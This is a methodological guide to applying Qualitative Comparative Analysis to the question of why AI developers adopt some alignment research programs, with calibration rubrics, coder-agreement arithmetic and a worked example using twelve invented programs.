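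Alignment research is mostly in the second situation. Arb Research's 2025 review alone lists 74 agendas, and new ones start every year. A new team that consults the results wants to know about its own program, which is not among the twelve. A narrower study can come closer to covering a complete population. For example, a researcher could try to include every agenda from 2021 to 2023 that a developer could have adopted, since no new agendas can start in that period. But abandoned programs leave few records, so it would be hard to know whether the list was complete. Glaesser also warns that readers may apply an explanation to other cases even if the researcher did not intend this.

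Extra cases are still limited. *Cases, case populations and generalization* (2024), a chapter in a QCA textbook, stresses that cases must be comparable, so researchers should choose a population that is similar on key background conditions. Expanding from twelve programs to the 18 needed for five conditions might mean including agendas from another period, or theoretical work that no developer could have used. Each added program also takes time to study in depth.

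Splitting one program into two cases that share a single adoption decision does not help either. The calculated chance of a clean table halves, but the researcher has learned nothing new, because the calculation is valid only for cases whose outcomes are independent.

### Ways to reduce the number of conditions

The easiest condition to drop is one that never varies. If all twelve programs have public code, public code can't explain why developers adopted only some of them. Rubinson and colleagues note that such a condition may be trivially necessary, as oxygen is for both war and peace, may describe the scope of the sample, or may be a sign of bad calibration. Dropping it removes half the truth table's rows, all of them empty, and loses no information about differences between the programs. The finding still applies only to programs with public code, and the researcher has to say so. If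 eleven programs have public code and one doesn't, dropping the condition is riskier, because that one program may have failed because its code wasn't public.

Missing data can also determine how many conditions to use. Befani explains that QCA can't handle missing values, so the researcher must remove either the case or the condition. Suppose nobody can find the cost of four of the twelve programs. Keeping low cost (L) leaves eight programs and four conditions, and in Marx and Dusa's simulation only 60% of random tables of that size had a contradiction. Dropping L leaves twelve programs and three conditions, and 98% of random tables of that size had one. But without L, the analysis can't address cost, which may be what developers care about most.

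Another way is to merge related conditions. Befani gives the example of a nutrition program in Bangladesh with three conditions: whether the mother or the grandmother was trained, which of them controlled the household's food, and whether the program handed out food supplements. Children's nutrition improved in two situations, both with supplements. In one, the mother was trained and controlled the food, and in the other, the grandmother did both. Merging the first two conditions into one, whether the trained woman also controlled the food, cut the truth table from eight rows to four. It also left a single path to better nutrition, in which the trained woman controlled the food and the program handed out supplements.

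That merger preserved the difference that mattered, but others may not. Suppose a researcher combines an embedded team (E) and an outside requirement (R) into "has influence over the developer". If the true rule is L\*M + R, an expensive, unmeasured program succeeds when a regulator requires it and fails when it has only an embedded team. The merged table puts both programs in the same row, which creates a contradiction. Combining L and M into "good value" would fit this rule perfectly, but the researcher could no longer find out whether both were needed. A merger chosen after looking at the outcomes, as in the nutrition example, also needs a reason that would have made sense beforehand.

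Schneider and Wagemann (2006), in *Reducing complexity in Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, propose analyzing the conditions in two steps, and apply this to the consolidation of democracy. The first step analyzes the remote conditions, which form the stable background, to find contexts that favor the outcome. The second step combines those contexts with the proximate conditions, which are closer to the outcome. If the outcome is adoption, the remote conditions could be an outside requirement, the size of the developer and public concern about a harm, and the proximate conditions could be E, L and M. The first table would have eight rows. If the first step produced one favorable context, the second table would combine it with the three proximate conditions and have 16 rows. A single table with all six conditions would have 64.

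Using smaller tables also creates problems. The first step leaves out the proximate conditions, so the researcher has to tolerate contradictions that those conditions might explain. The researcher could also drop a background condition that matters only for cheap techniques, because it looks irrelevant until cost enters the analysis. Dividing conditions into remote and proximate takes judgment too. For example, a legal requirement is remote if the law predates the program, but proximate if the team lobbied for it.

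It may be better to give each outcome its own short list of conditions. Befani describes an evaluation of an African governance program that used a different selection from 18 conditions for each of three outcomes, with only five conditions common to all three. For alignment research, low cost may matter much more for use in a released model than for use in a developer's tests. But each outcome then needs a separate analysis, and even the shorter lists can be far too long for a dozen cases.

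Trying many versions of the list weakens the evidence, however the researcher shortens it. Befani notes that researchers usually test more than one model before they find a satisfactory one. Ten candidate conditions contain 120 possible sets of three. If the outcomes were coin flips and the programs fell into rows at random, about three of those sets would give a table without contradictions. About 28 of the 210 possible sets of four would do the same. A researcher who reports only the set that worked can stay within Marx and Dusa's limit and still report noise. Choosing the conditions before coding the outcomes avoids this, and a researcher who changes them later can report how many sets they tried.

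## Turning evidence into membership scores

Once low cost (L) is chosen as a condition, calibration determines which programs have it. Schneider and Wagemann (2012), in *Sets, set membership, and calibration*, warn that the usefulness of set-theoretic methods depends on calibrating properly. With twelve programs, one doubtful score can change whether a row of the truth table contains any programs.

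### From a variable to a set

Cost is a variable that a researcher can measure, for example as a percentage added to the expense of running a model. "Programs cheap enough to adopt" is a set, and measurement alone can't establish its boundary. A researcher who finds that one technique adds 4% and another 12% still doesn't know whether either is cheap. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Ragin compares this to measuring temperature. A reading of 20 degrees Celsius is meaningful because water freezes at 0 and boils at 100. A scale that only ranked objects from colder to warmer couldn't show whether any of them was hot.

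*A Handout for Getting Calibration Right* (Rutten 2025) divides the work into two questions: what it means to be a case of something, and how to recognize one. A technique might count as low cost if a developer could run it on all its traffic without raising prices. The researcher then needs a number or other evidence that marks this point.

Splitting the programs at their median can give misleading membership scores. Suppose twelve programs' techniques add between 0.5% and 4% to running costs. A median split labels six of them costly, although a developer might hardly notice the added cost of any of the twelve. If the researcher then replaces a few cheap programs with expensive ones, some programs labeled costly will be relabeled cheap, even though their costs haven't changed. Ragin (2024), in *QCA Research Notes*, accepts cutoffs taken from the sample's distribution only as a last resort.

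Ragin's example of a well-documented calibration uses the US military's entrance test. Full membership in "high score" starts at the 93rd percentile and full non-membership at the 65th, because the military uses its own category boundaries at those percentiles to place recruits. It has no such boundary at the 80th percentile, where the crossover is set, so even a careful calibration can depend on judgment for its most important threshold.

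Outside reasons for scoring an alignment technique's cost could come from interviews with the engineers who decide what to deploy, or from what developers already pay for other safeguards. They can't come from the adoption decisions under study. If a researcher infers that a technique was cheap enough because a developer adopted it, low cost will accompany adoption by definition.

The label matters for the negation too. The negation of "low cost" (~L) is "not low cost", which includes moderate costs as well as high ones. With the anchors in Ragin's notes, for example, a person with 14 years of education has a membership of 0.25 in both "low education" and "high education". If a researcher's theory is that very expensive techniques fail, the researcher needs to calibrate "high cost" separately.

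### Scoring documents and interviews

Most conditions in the adoption example have no natural numerical measure. The evidence comes from papers, job histories and interviews, so the researcher needs a rubric with a written rule for each score. Four scores are often enough: 0 for fully out of the set, 0.33 for more out than in, 0.67 for more in than out, and 1 for fully in.

The list deliberately leaves out 0.5. Ragin describes this score, the crossover, as the point of greatest ambiguity, but Rutten argues that no case should sit on it, since a case can't have both too much of a characteristic to be a non-member and too little to be a member. A score of 0.5 also causes a practical problem, because a program with that score belongs to no row of the truth table and so drops out of the analysis. In a study of twelve programs, losing one means losing a twelfth of the data.

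Rutten also points out that the values between 0 and 1 are fairly arbitrary. A researcher could use 0.25 and 0.75 just as well, as long as the same words get the same score for every condition. The number of levels should depend on how many the researcher can define, not on how finely the data vary.

Rubinson and Ragin offer a useful model. They analyzed interviews with 39 Mexican women whom the United States had sent back across the border, and scored how strongly each was embedded in the US. They gave a 1 to a woman who called the country home and had lived there for at least six years. They gave 0.8 for two years of residence or for any past residence combined with family at her destination, 0.6 for past residence or family alone, and 0 for neither. Three of the four scores are above the crossover, and they see no need for the scores to be symmetric around it. More importantly, each level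 is defined by facts that a second coder can look for in a transcript.

### A rubric for "team embedded with a developer"

The rubric below, written for this reference, does the same for E, the set of "programs whose lead team worked closely with a frontier developer". The coder considers the year before the program's first public result or its adoption, whichever came first.

| Score | Rule | Evidence to look for |
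| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A frontier developer employed most of the people leading the work | Author affiliations, contribution statements, job histories |
| 0.67 | Most leaders worked elsewhere, but for at least six months the team worked regularly with a developer's staff and could test on its internal models | Joint papers, access agreements, interviews with both sides |
| 0.33 | A developer gave limited help, such as funding, early access to a model, a single round of testing or comments on a draft | Acknowledgments, funding statements |
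| 0 | The team used only what any customer or reader could get | Methods sections, an interview confirming that there was no other contact |

The crossover falls between occasional and sustained contact because embedding should help by letting the team adapt its technique to the developer's systems and know who makes decisions there. A grant or one round of comments does little to make either possible. This reasoning does not depend on the twelve programs.

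The rubric also needs rules for awkward cases. Coders score the lead team and ignore minor contributors. A team that meets the criteria for two scores gets the higher one. If nobody can confirm that a team had no contact, the coder marks the score as missing rather than 0, because the public record may not show every contact.

Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that screens conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous content, are easy to score. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced them as the work of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, with a few outside authors, so the program scores 1. Its outside testers are harder to score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), which describes the successor system, thanks the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and FAR.AI, a research organization, for attacking versions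 of that system. If FAR.AI's testing were a separate case, the acknowledgment would support a score of 0.33. A coder would need evidence of a longer arrangement to give it 0.67.

### Two coders and few scores

Two people should independently score every program using the same file of evidence. *Anchored Calibration* (Legewie 2017) treats reliable scoring as decisive for a study's credibility.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of programs on which the coders agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

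kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of twelve invented programs is above the crossover for E. They agree that five are in the set and four are out, and they disagree about the other three. The first coder includes two of those three, and the second includes the third. Observed agreement is 9/12, or 0.75. The first coder includes seven programs in total and the second six, so chance agreement is (7/12 × 6/12) + (5/12 × 6/12), or 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.5.

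With twelve programs, that figure is weak evidence of how reliable the rubric is. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.99. Kappa can also be low even when coders mostly agree, if nearly every program is in the set. If each coder excludes one program, but not the same one, they agree on ten of twelve, and kappa is slightly below zero. Publishing both coders' scores and listing the disputes is more useful.

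Disagreements between coders matter most when their scores fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 crossover. Scores of 0.67 and 1 put a program in the same row, while scores of 0.33 and 0.67 put it in different rows. This risk grows with the number of conditions. If coders agree about the side of the crossover 90% of the time on each of four conditions, and their disagreements are independent, they will put a program in the same row only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so about four of the twelve programs would be in different rows.

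The coders shouldn't settle a dispute by averaging, because the average of 0.33 and 0.67 is 0.5, which places the program neither in nor out of the set. They should go back to the evidence and check whether one of them missed a fact or the rule is unclear. If they change the rule, they have to rescore all twelve programs under the new one. A third person can decide any disputes that remain.

For each score, the researcher records the evidence, its date, the two original scores and the reason for the final one. For numerical conditions, Ragin recommends a table with the name of the set, the source variable and the three anchors, plus an appendix that justifies each anchor. Readers need this information because the choice of anchors can produce a result by itself. Setting the threshold for full membership too strictly lowers the scores on a condition and makes it look more consistently sufficient,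 while setting it too laxly raises them and makes the condition look more consistently necessary.

### The direct method for numbers

Where a condition does have a number behind it, Ragin's direct method calculates a score from three anchors. The researcher chooses the values that mark full membership, the crossover and full non-membership. The method gives them log odds of +3, 0 and −3, and places other values in proportion to their distance from the crossover. It then converts the log odds, z, into membership:

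membership = e^z / (1 + e^z)

The three anchors receive scores of about 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. Values beyond the outer anchors approach 1 or 0 without reaching them. A given difference in cost changes the score most near the crossover.

In a set such as "low cost", smaller numbers mean higher membership. If x is the added cost, f the anchor for full membership, c the crossover and n the anchor for full non-membership, then

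z = 3 × (c − x) / (c − f) when x is at or below c

z = −3 × (x − c) / (n − c) when x is above c

Sharma and colleagues report that Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Suppose a researcher sets the anchors at 1%, 10% and 30%:

1. The cost is 13.7 points above the crossover, and full non-membership is 20 points above it.
2. The log odds are −3 × 13.7 / 20, or −2.055.
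3. Membership is 0.128 / 1.128, or 0.11.

With anchors at 5%, 25% and 50%, the same cost is 1.3 percentage points below the crossover. The log odds are 3 × 1.3 / 20, or 0.195, so membership is 0.55. The same evidence now puts the program in "low cost" instead of "not low cost", and therefore in a different row of the truth table.

Ragin shows a similar jump for Turkey. With an income of $2,980 per person, it scores 0.08 in the set of developed countries and 0.57 in the set of countries that are at least moderately developed. The two scores are compatible because the sets have different names and meanings. The safeguard's two scores are both meant to describe "low cost", so the researcher has to choose one group of anchors and defend it. An interview with someone who has turned down a safeguard as too expensive would help more than any calculation. The researcher can later move the anchors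 systematically to test whether the choice affects the final paths.

A score of 0.11 is the program's degree of membership in the set of cheap programs, not an 11% chance that it is cheap. Ragin illustrates the difference with the statement "beer is a deadly poison," which might have a truth value of 0.05. People drink beer without concern, but they would not touch a drink with a 5% chance of being deadly poison.

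Rutten would limit the direct method to data with equal steps and a true zero, such as added computing cost. An engineer's rating of that cost from 1 to 5 doesn't meet this requirement, so it needs a rubric instead.

A technique can also have drawbacks other than the computing it uses. An early prototype of the classifiers resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests. Rutten advises calibrating such indicators separately and then combining them with "and" or "or", depending on what the set means. If a technique scores 0.95 for low computing use and 0.33 for few needless refusals, and a developer would insist on both, "and" gives the lower score, 0.33. Averaging would give 0.64, which would obscure the low score on refusals.

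### A cost that fell after adoption

Cunningham and colleagues describe a successor that they say adds only 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation did. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total added computing at roughly 1% of what the model itself uses.

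| Version | Added cost | Score with anchors 1%, 10%, 30% | Score with anchors 5%, 25%, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 23.7% | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2026 | about 1% | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The two percentages have different bases. The 2026 figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, while the 2025 figure comes from tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. If the guarded model cost five times as much to run, 23.7% would shrink to 4.7%, and the score with the stricter anchors would rise from 0.11 to 0.85 without any improvement in the technique. The direct comparison by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that most of the fall is real, but a cost rubric still has to specify which model the percentage refers to.

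It also has to specify the date at which overhead is measured. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these classifiers in May 2025, before the low-overhead version existed. A coder who used the 2026 figure would record that a developer adopted a low-overhead technique. A coder who used the 2025 figure and the stricter anchors would record that the developer adopted a high-overhead one, though the overhead on Opus 4 itself may have been lower than 23.7%. Adoption may even have helped reduce the overhead, because a developer that runs a safeguard on every conversation has good reason to make it more efficient.

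### Crisp, multi-value and fuzzy scores

The scores so far have allowed degrees of membership. A researcher could instead use crisp sets, which allow only 0 or 1, or multi-value QCA, in which a condition has several distinct categories. For E, these might be "outside", "partner" and "inside". The choice affects how thinly the twelve programs are spread across the possible combinations of conditions.

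| Scoring of E, L, M and R | Rows | Fewest possible empty rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All crisp | 16 | 4 |
| E in three categories, the rest crisp | 24 | 12 |
| All four in three categories | 81 | 69 |
| All fuzzy | 16 | 4 |

Multi-value scoring is worth this drawback only if a middle category has its own effect. Haesebrouck (2016), in *The Added Value of Multi-Value Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, constructs an example about governments and military force. Early in the electoral cycle all governments use force, in the middle only popular ones do, and near the end only unpopular ones do. Multi-value QCA recovers all three rules. A fuzzy version, which treats the middle of the cycle as 0.4 membership in "early", recovers only the rule that popular governments use force early on.

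Something similar could be true of alignment teams. A partner might succeed where outsiders fail for lack of access and insiders fail for lack of independence. With twelve programs, though, a three-way split of E leaves at least half the rows empty. Researchers also seldom use the method. Haesebrouck counted 13 applications since its introduction in 2003, compared with 237 for crisp sets and 213 for fuzzy sets.

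Fuzzy scores preserve differences of degree without adding rows to the truth table, but they don't add cases. For example, a program might score 0.67 in E, 0.11 in L, 1 in M and 0.33 in R. Its membership in the row E\*~L\*M\*~R is the lowest of 0.67, 0.89, 1 and 0.67, which is 0.67. Its membership in every other row is 0.33 or less. As long as no score is exactly 0.5, each program has more than 0.5 membership in exactly one row, so twelve programs fill no more rows with fuzzy scores than with crisp ones.

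Fuzzy scores can also make weak evidence look better. The fuzzy consistency of a path is the sum of the lower of each program's path and outcome scores, divided by the sum of the path scores. Suppose three programs are fully in a path, and developers adopted two of them. Crisp consistency is 2/3, or 0.67. Suppose also that seven of the other nine programs have a membership of 0.33 in the path, and that developers adopted all seven for other reasons. Fuzzy consistency is then (2 + 7 × 0.33) / (3 + 7 × 0.33), or 0.81, which passes the usual threshold of 0.8 even though all seven are more out of the path than in it.

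Rutten regards this as a basic flaw and sees nothing wrong with crisp sets, while Rubinson and Ragin recommend continuous fuzzy sets wherever the data allow them. Software also reports a stricter measure, the proportional reduction in inconsistency, which discounts programs that support both adoption and non-adoption. It doesn't help in this example because the outcome is yes or no, so no program supports both and the measure stays at 0.81.

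For a dozen programs, a researcher can reasonably mix methods, using the direct method for cost, a four-level rubric for embedding, and a crisp score for an outside requirement if the law is clear. The researcher can then round every score to 0 or 1 and recalculate each path's consistency. If a path passes only with the fuzzy scores, its support comes from programs that don't really belong to it.

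### Coders who know the outcome

A coder who knows that a developer adopted a technique may read "moderate cost" as low, but read the same words as high for a technique that failed. To reduce this bias, one person can remove any mention of adoption from the files before others score them. This won't work for famous programs, since anyone qualified to judge them knows their outcomes. Coders from a neighboring field may know less, and each coder can record which outcomes they already knew.

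Hiding the outcome conflicts with a common view of QCA as a dialogue between ideas and evidence. Rutten advises researchers to update their calibrations if they can't interpret the solution, and would sometimes prefer a less robust calibration that makes better sense. This is risky with twelve cases. If four scores could reasonably fall on either side of the crossover, there are 16 possible tables, and one of them will probably yield a plausible explanation. Returning to the cases is still worthwhile when it uncovers a mistake, as long as the researcher holds every program to the same standard and publishes the results from before and after the correction.

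Self-reported evidence has its own biases, as the 23.7% overhead figure shows. Sharma and colleagues presented it as compatible with "deployment viability". Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), called the increase moderate and said the whole system had "only minimal additional cost". A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the overhead and refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the same system. All three accounts came from Anthropic, and several people worked on both papers. The reported number barely changed, but each text described it in terms that suited what it was introducing.

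Coders should therefore prefer numbers to descriptions when scoring, but sometimes they have only a description. OpenAI states in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it monitors the model's tool use for misaligned behavior "with significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. A developer might stress cost to show commitment or play it down to show that a method is practical. The phrase supports a score below the crossover for low cost, but gives little basis for choosing between 0 and 0.33.

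Several documents may also repeat one claim. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, lists both the 23.7% and the 1% figures but takes them from Anthropic, so a coder who treats it as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

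## From a table of programs to paths: a worked example

The twelve programs in the table below are invented. Developers adopt a program exactly when its technique is low-cost and has a measured benefit, or when its team is embedded with a developer and someone outside requires the technique (L\*M + E\*R). A researcher would see only the scores, not this rule. The scores are crisp, complete and free of errors, which makes the analysis easier than it would be with real programs.

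| Programs | E | L | M | R | Adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 7, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 9, 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

Programs with the same scores share a line, so this table is also the truth table without its empty rows. Six programs succeed and six fail. Together they fill eight of the 16 possible rows, and no row is contradictory.

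Five of the eight filled rows contain only one program. Small studies typically accept such rows, according to *Studying configurations with qualitative comparative analysis* (Greckhamer, Furnari and colleagues, 2018). Requiring at least two programs per row would discard five programs, including 4, 5 and 6, and the analysis would miss the second route to adoption.

### Testing each condition for necessity

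If a condition is necessary, all or nearly all of the adopted programs have it. The first column of figures below gives the share of adopted programs that have each condition. Among the programs that have the condition, the second column gives the share that developers adopted.

| Condition | Adopted programs that have it | Programs with it that developers adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E, embedded team | 5 of 6 (0.83) | 5 of 6 (0.83) |
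| L, low cost | 4 of 6 (0.67) | 4 of 5 (0.80) |
| M, measured benefit | 5 of 6 (0.83) | 5 of 8 (0.63) |
| R, required from outside | 2 of 6 (0.33) | 2 of 2 (1.00) |

No condition, present or absent, reaches the usual cutoff of 0.9, so none is necessary. Among the absent conditions, ~R scores highest, at four of six. Program 4 is the only exception for E, and program 6 is the only exception for M. If someone had wrongly coded program 4 as embedded, E would have scored 1 and passed.

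If a condition passes, the second column shows whether its necessity is trivial. Ragin, in *Set Relations in Social Research*, points out that almost all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk, but milk drinkers vastly outnumber addicts, so milk is irrelevant as a necessary condition. Legewie (2013), in *An Introduction to Applied Data Analysis with Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, suggests that the share in the second column should be above 0.5.

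The same share also measures how close a condition comes to being sufficient. E scores 0.83 and L scores 0.80, so both meet the usual cutoff of 0.8, although neither is sufficient under the true rule. A researcher who stopped at single conditions might tell funders that embedding a team is almost always enough. Program 11 had an embedded team and failed, but E's score averages that failure with five successes. In the truth table, program 11 has its own row, with a consistency of 0.

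Conditions joined by "or" pass the necessity test more easily, because the combined set contains more programs. Every adopted program was cheap or required, so L + R scores 1, as do E + L, E + M and M + R. All four results follow from the true rule, since a program on either route must have at least one condition from each pair. But a researcher should report such a result only if the pair represents a single idea. L + R might mean that adopting the technique is a small burden or refusing it is a large one, but it's hard to find a single idea behind E + M.

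### Reducing the table by hand

The researcher next looks for combinations that are sufficient for adoption:

1. Write out the four successful rows: E\*L\*M\*~R, ~E\*L\*M\*~R, E\*~L\*M\*R and E\*~L\*~M\*R.
2. The first two differ only in E. Developers adopted the programs in both rows, so E made no difference there, and the two rows become L\*M\*~R.
3. The last two differ only in M, so they become E\*~L\*R.
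4. The two results involve different conditions, so the researcher can't combine them any further.

The result is

L\*M\*~R + E\*~L\*R → adoption

This is the conservative solution, which uses only rows that contain programs. The intermediate and parsimonious solutions can be simpler because they also rely on assumptions about the empty rows.

Each path contains one part of the true rule plus an unnecessary restriction, ~R in the first path and ~L in the second. Both restrictions appear because no program in the data was both cheap and required. To remove ~R from the first path, the researcher would need a successful program that was cheap, measured and required. The formula is therefore too narrow. Under the true rule, developers would adopt every program that fits the formula, but also some that don't.

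Sixteen rows are manageable by hand, but software prevents slips and makes the analysis easy to repeat. COMPASSS, an international consortium of QCA researchers, lists 15 free tools for QCA and related methods. The best known are fsQCA, a program with menus by Ragin and Sean Davey, and the QCA package for the statistical language R. The *fs/QCA Home Page* offers version 4.1, from June 2023, for Windows and Mac. The R package is based on the Quine-McCluskey algorithm (R Documentation, *About the QCA package*), which makes the same pairwise comparisons as above, but exhaustively. R takes longer to learn, but *QCA in a Nutshell* (Oana, Schneider and Thomann, 2021) recommends it partly because researchers can save every step as a script others can rerun.

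### What the paths mean for a funder

The first path, L\*M\*~R, means that developers adopted every technique that was cheap, had a measured benefit and was not required, whether or not the team was embedded. Programs 4 and 12 both had outside teams and cheap techniques that nobody required. Program 4 had a measured benefit and succeeded, while program 12 had none and failed. For a funder considering an outside team with a cheap but untested technique, this comparison favors paying to measure the technique's benefit over paying to place the team inside a developer.

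In the second path, E\*~L\*R, developers adopted expensive techniques when the teams were embedded and someone outside required the techniques, with or without a measured benefit. Program 11, which was expensive, had an embedded team and a measured benefit but failed. Program 5 differed only in being required, and it succeeded. On this path, another measurement would be a poor use of money, and a funder of expensive techniques might do better to support work on standards or regulation.

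The ~R in the first path does not mean that a team with a low-cost technique should avoid regulators, nor does the ~L in the second mean that high cost helps. Under the true rule, the second path does need an embedded team, but the table can't show this because no required program had an outside team.

Rubinson and colleagues insist that researchers explain how a combination produces the outcome, not just present a formula. For example, if having both friends and a job is sufficient for happiness, the reason may be that friends meet emotional needs and a job meets material ones. For the second path, a requirement might make it hard for the developer to refuse, and an embedded team might make an expensive technique workable in the developer's systems. The histories of programs 5 and 6 would have to support this explanation. If the developer had decided to adopt program 6 before anyone required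 it, only program 5 would remain as evidence for the path.

### Consistency and coverage of the paths

Consistency is the share of programs on a path that developers adopted. Coverage is the share of adopted programs that are on the path.

| Path | Programs | Consistency | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L\*M\*~R | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| E\*~L\*R | 5, 6 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
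| Both together | 1 to 6 | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |

Perfect consistency is weak evidence when a path has so few programs. Ragin would find 17 successes out of 20 more convincing than three out of three, which "might well be happenstance". The second path has only two programs, so its perfect consistency could easily be due to chance.

Adding conditions to a path often raises its consistency by removing exceptions but lowers its coverage by leaving fewer cases on it. Embedding alone covers five of the six successes with a consistency of 0.83, while L\*M\*~R covers four with a consistency of 1. In an extreme example from Ragin, Americans with excellent grades, high test scores, rich and educated parents and Ivy League degrees may all avoid poverty, but they are a tiny share of those who do. Researchers should check consistency first, because the coverage of an inconsistent path has no useful meaning.

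A path with low coverage can still be important. Rubinson and colleagues draw an analogy to lung cancer, where other causes shouldn't be ignored just because smoking is the most common one. A team whose technique can't be made cheap can take only the second path, even if few programs have taken it.

Paths can also overlap. In an analysis of how young white men in the United States avoided poverty, Ragin found that college education covered 42.5% of the outcome, and high test scores combined with high parental income covered 20.4%. Together the two paths covered only 46.3%, because the first covers most of what the second does. A path's unique coverage is this total minus the other path's coverage, which gives 25.9% for college education and 3.8% for the combination. In the invented table no program is on both paths, so each path's unique coverage equals its ordinary, or raw, coverage.

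With six successes, one program changes coverage by 17 percentage points, so listing the programs on each path, as Legewie recommends, is more informative than the percentage alone. Legewie treats total coverage below 0.75 as a sign of a badly specified model, and two unexplained successes out of six would put coverage below that threshold. Rubinson and colleagues are more lenient and ask only that the researcher explain low coverage.

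### The same measures with fuzzy scores

With fuzzy sets, a program's membership in a path is the lowest of its scores on the path's conditions, and consistency and coverage compare memberships instead of counting programs. If X is membership in the path, Y is membership in the outcome and Σ means the sum over all programs, then

consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X

coverage = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y

A third measure, the proportional reduction in inconsistency (PRI), also uses membership in non-adoption, ~Y, which is 1 − Y:

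PRI = [Σ min(X, Y) − Σ min(X, Y, ~Y)] / [Σ X − Σ min(X, Y, ~Y)]

Here are four more invented programs, separate from the twelve, with their scores for the path L\*M\*~R. Their outcome scores could reflect how widely a developer uses each technique.

| L | M | ~R | X | Y | ~Y | min(X, Y) | min(X, Y, ~Y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
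| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | | Sum | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Consistency is 2.4 / 2.5, or 0.96. Coverage is 2.4 / 2.9, or 0.83. PRI is (2.4 − 0.7) / (2.5 − 0.7), or 0.94.

Only the second program scores higher in the path than in the outcome, and the difference is 0.1. Ragin's earlier fuzzy measure counted cases, so it would have given a consistency of three out of four, or 0.75. The newer formula penalizes a small excess less than a large one, but even a large one may not disqualify a path. In Ragin's hypothetical data on twelve countries, giving one country a score of 1 in the condition and 0.3 in the outcome lowers consistency only to 0.86, which still passes the usual cutoff even though that country contradicts the claim almost completely.

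PRI guards against a different problem, which is that the same program can support both adoption and non-adoption. A program with 0.4 membership in a path and 0.5 in adoption counts as full support for the path leading to adoption, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. But its membership in non-adoption is also 0.5, so it counts equally as support for the path leading to non-adoption. Suppose there are six such programs, plus one with 0.7 membership in the path and 0.3 in adoption. The path's consistency with adoption is 2.7 / 3.1, or 0.87, while its consistency with non-adoption is 1. PRI removes the support that both claims share, so the path's PRI for adoption is 0.

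Rohlfing (2016), in *Curiosities of QCA*, found a similar problem in real data on how parliaments oversee European Union affairs. One truth table row had a consistency of 0.78, above the conventional minimum of 0.75, but its only member, the Czech Republic, did not have the outcome. Rohlfing suggests also checking the crisp consistency of the row's members, which would be 0 here.

Greckhamer and colleagues put the usual PRI cutoff at about 0.7 and treat a PRI below 0.5 as a sign of significant inconsistency. If PRI and consistency differ substantially, Ragin advises following PRI. In a small crisp study, the exact consistency cutoff rarely matters. A row with three programs can only have a consistency of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.9 give the same result.

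### Analyzing the failures separately

Among the four rows of failed programs, three pairs of rows differ in only one condition. Dropping that condition gives a simpler term for each pair. The chart below marks the rows each term covers, with scores in the order E, L, M, R.

| Term | 0000 | 0010 | 1010 | 0100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ~E\*~L\*~R | x | x | | |
| ~E\*~M\*~R | x | | | x |
| ~L\*M\*~R | | x | x | |

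The second and third terms cover all four rows, so the first is redundant. *The Three Phases of Comparative Research Using QCA*, a set of teaching slides, uses the same kind of chart to reduce three terms to two in an invented example about pensions. For the failed programs the result is

~E\*~M\*~R + ~L\*M\*~R → no adoption

Each path covers three of the six failures. In the first path, an outside team's technique had no measured benefit and nobody required it. In the second, the technique had a measured benefit but was expensive, and nobody required it. Under the true rule, a measured benefit never hurts a program. It is part of the second path only because no program had an embedded team, high cost, no measured benefit and no requirement.

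None of the failed programs was required, so ~R also passes the necessity test for failure, with a consistency of 1 and a coverage of 6/10. Under the true rule, a required program with an outside team still fails if it is expensive or unmeasured. The data contain no such program, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that required programs never fail.

Simply negating the formula for success would be worse. The conservative solution covers none of the eight empty rows, so its negation would count all of them as failures. One of these rows is for programs with all four conditions, and developers would adopt such programs under the true rule.

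Negating the formula for an outcome does give the formula for its absence if the truth table is full and has no contradictory rows. *QCA in a Nutshell* describes a study by Freyburg and Garbe of 33 elections in sub-Saharan Africa, which fill all eight rows of a table with three conditions. Governments shut down the internet where an autocratic state owned a provider, or where there was electoral violence and no state-owned provider. They left it on where there was neither violence nor a state-owned provider, or where the state owned a provider but was not autocratic. The chapter presents this as evidence that shutdowns and their absence have different explanations, but the formula for absence is the exact negation of the formula for shutdowns, which is the only result a separate analysis of the same full table could have given.

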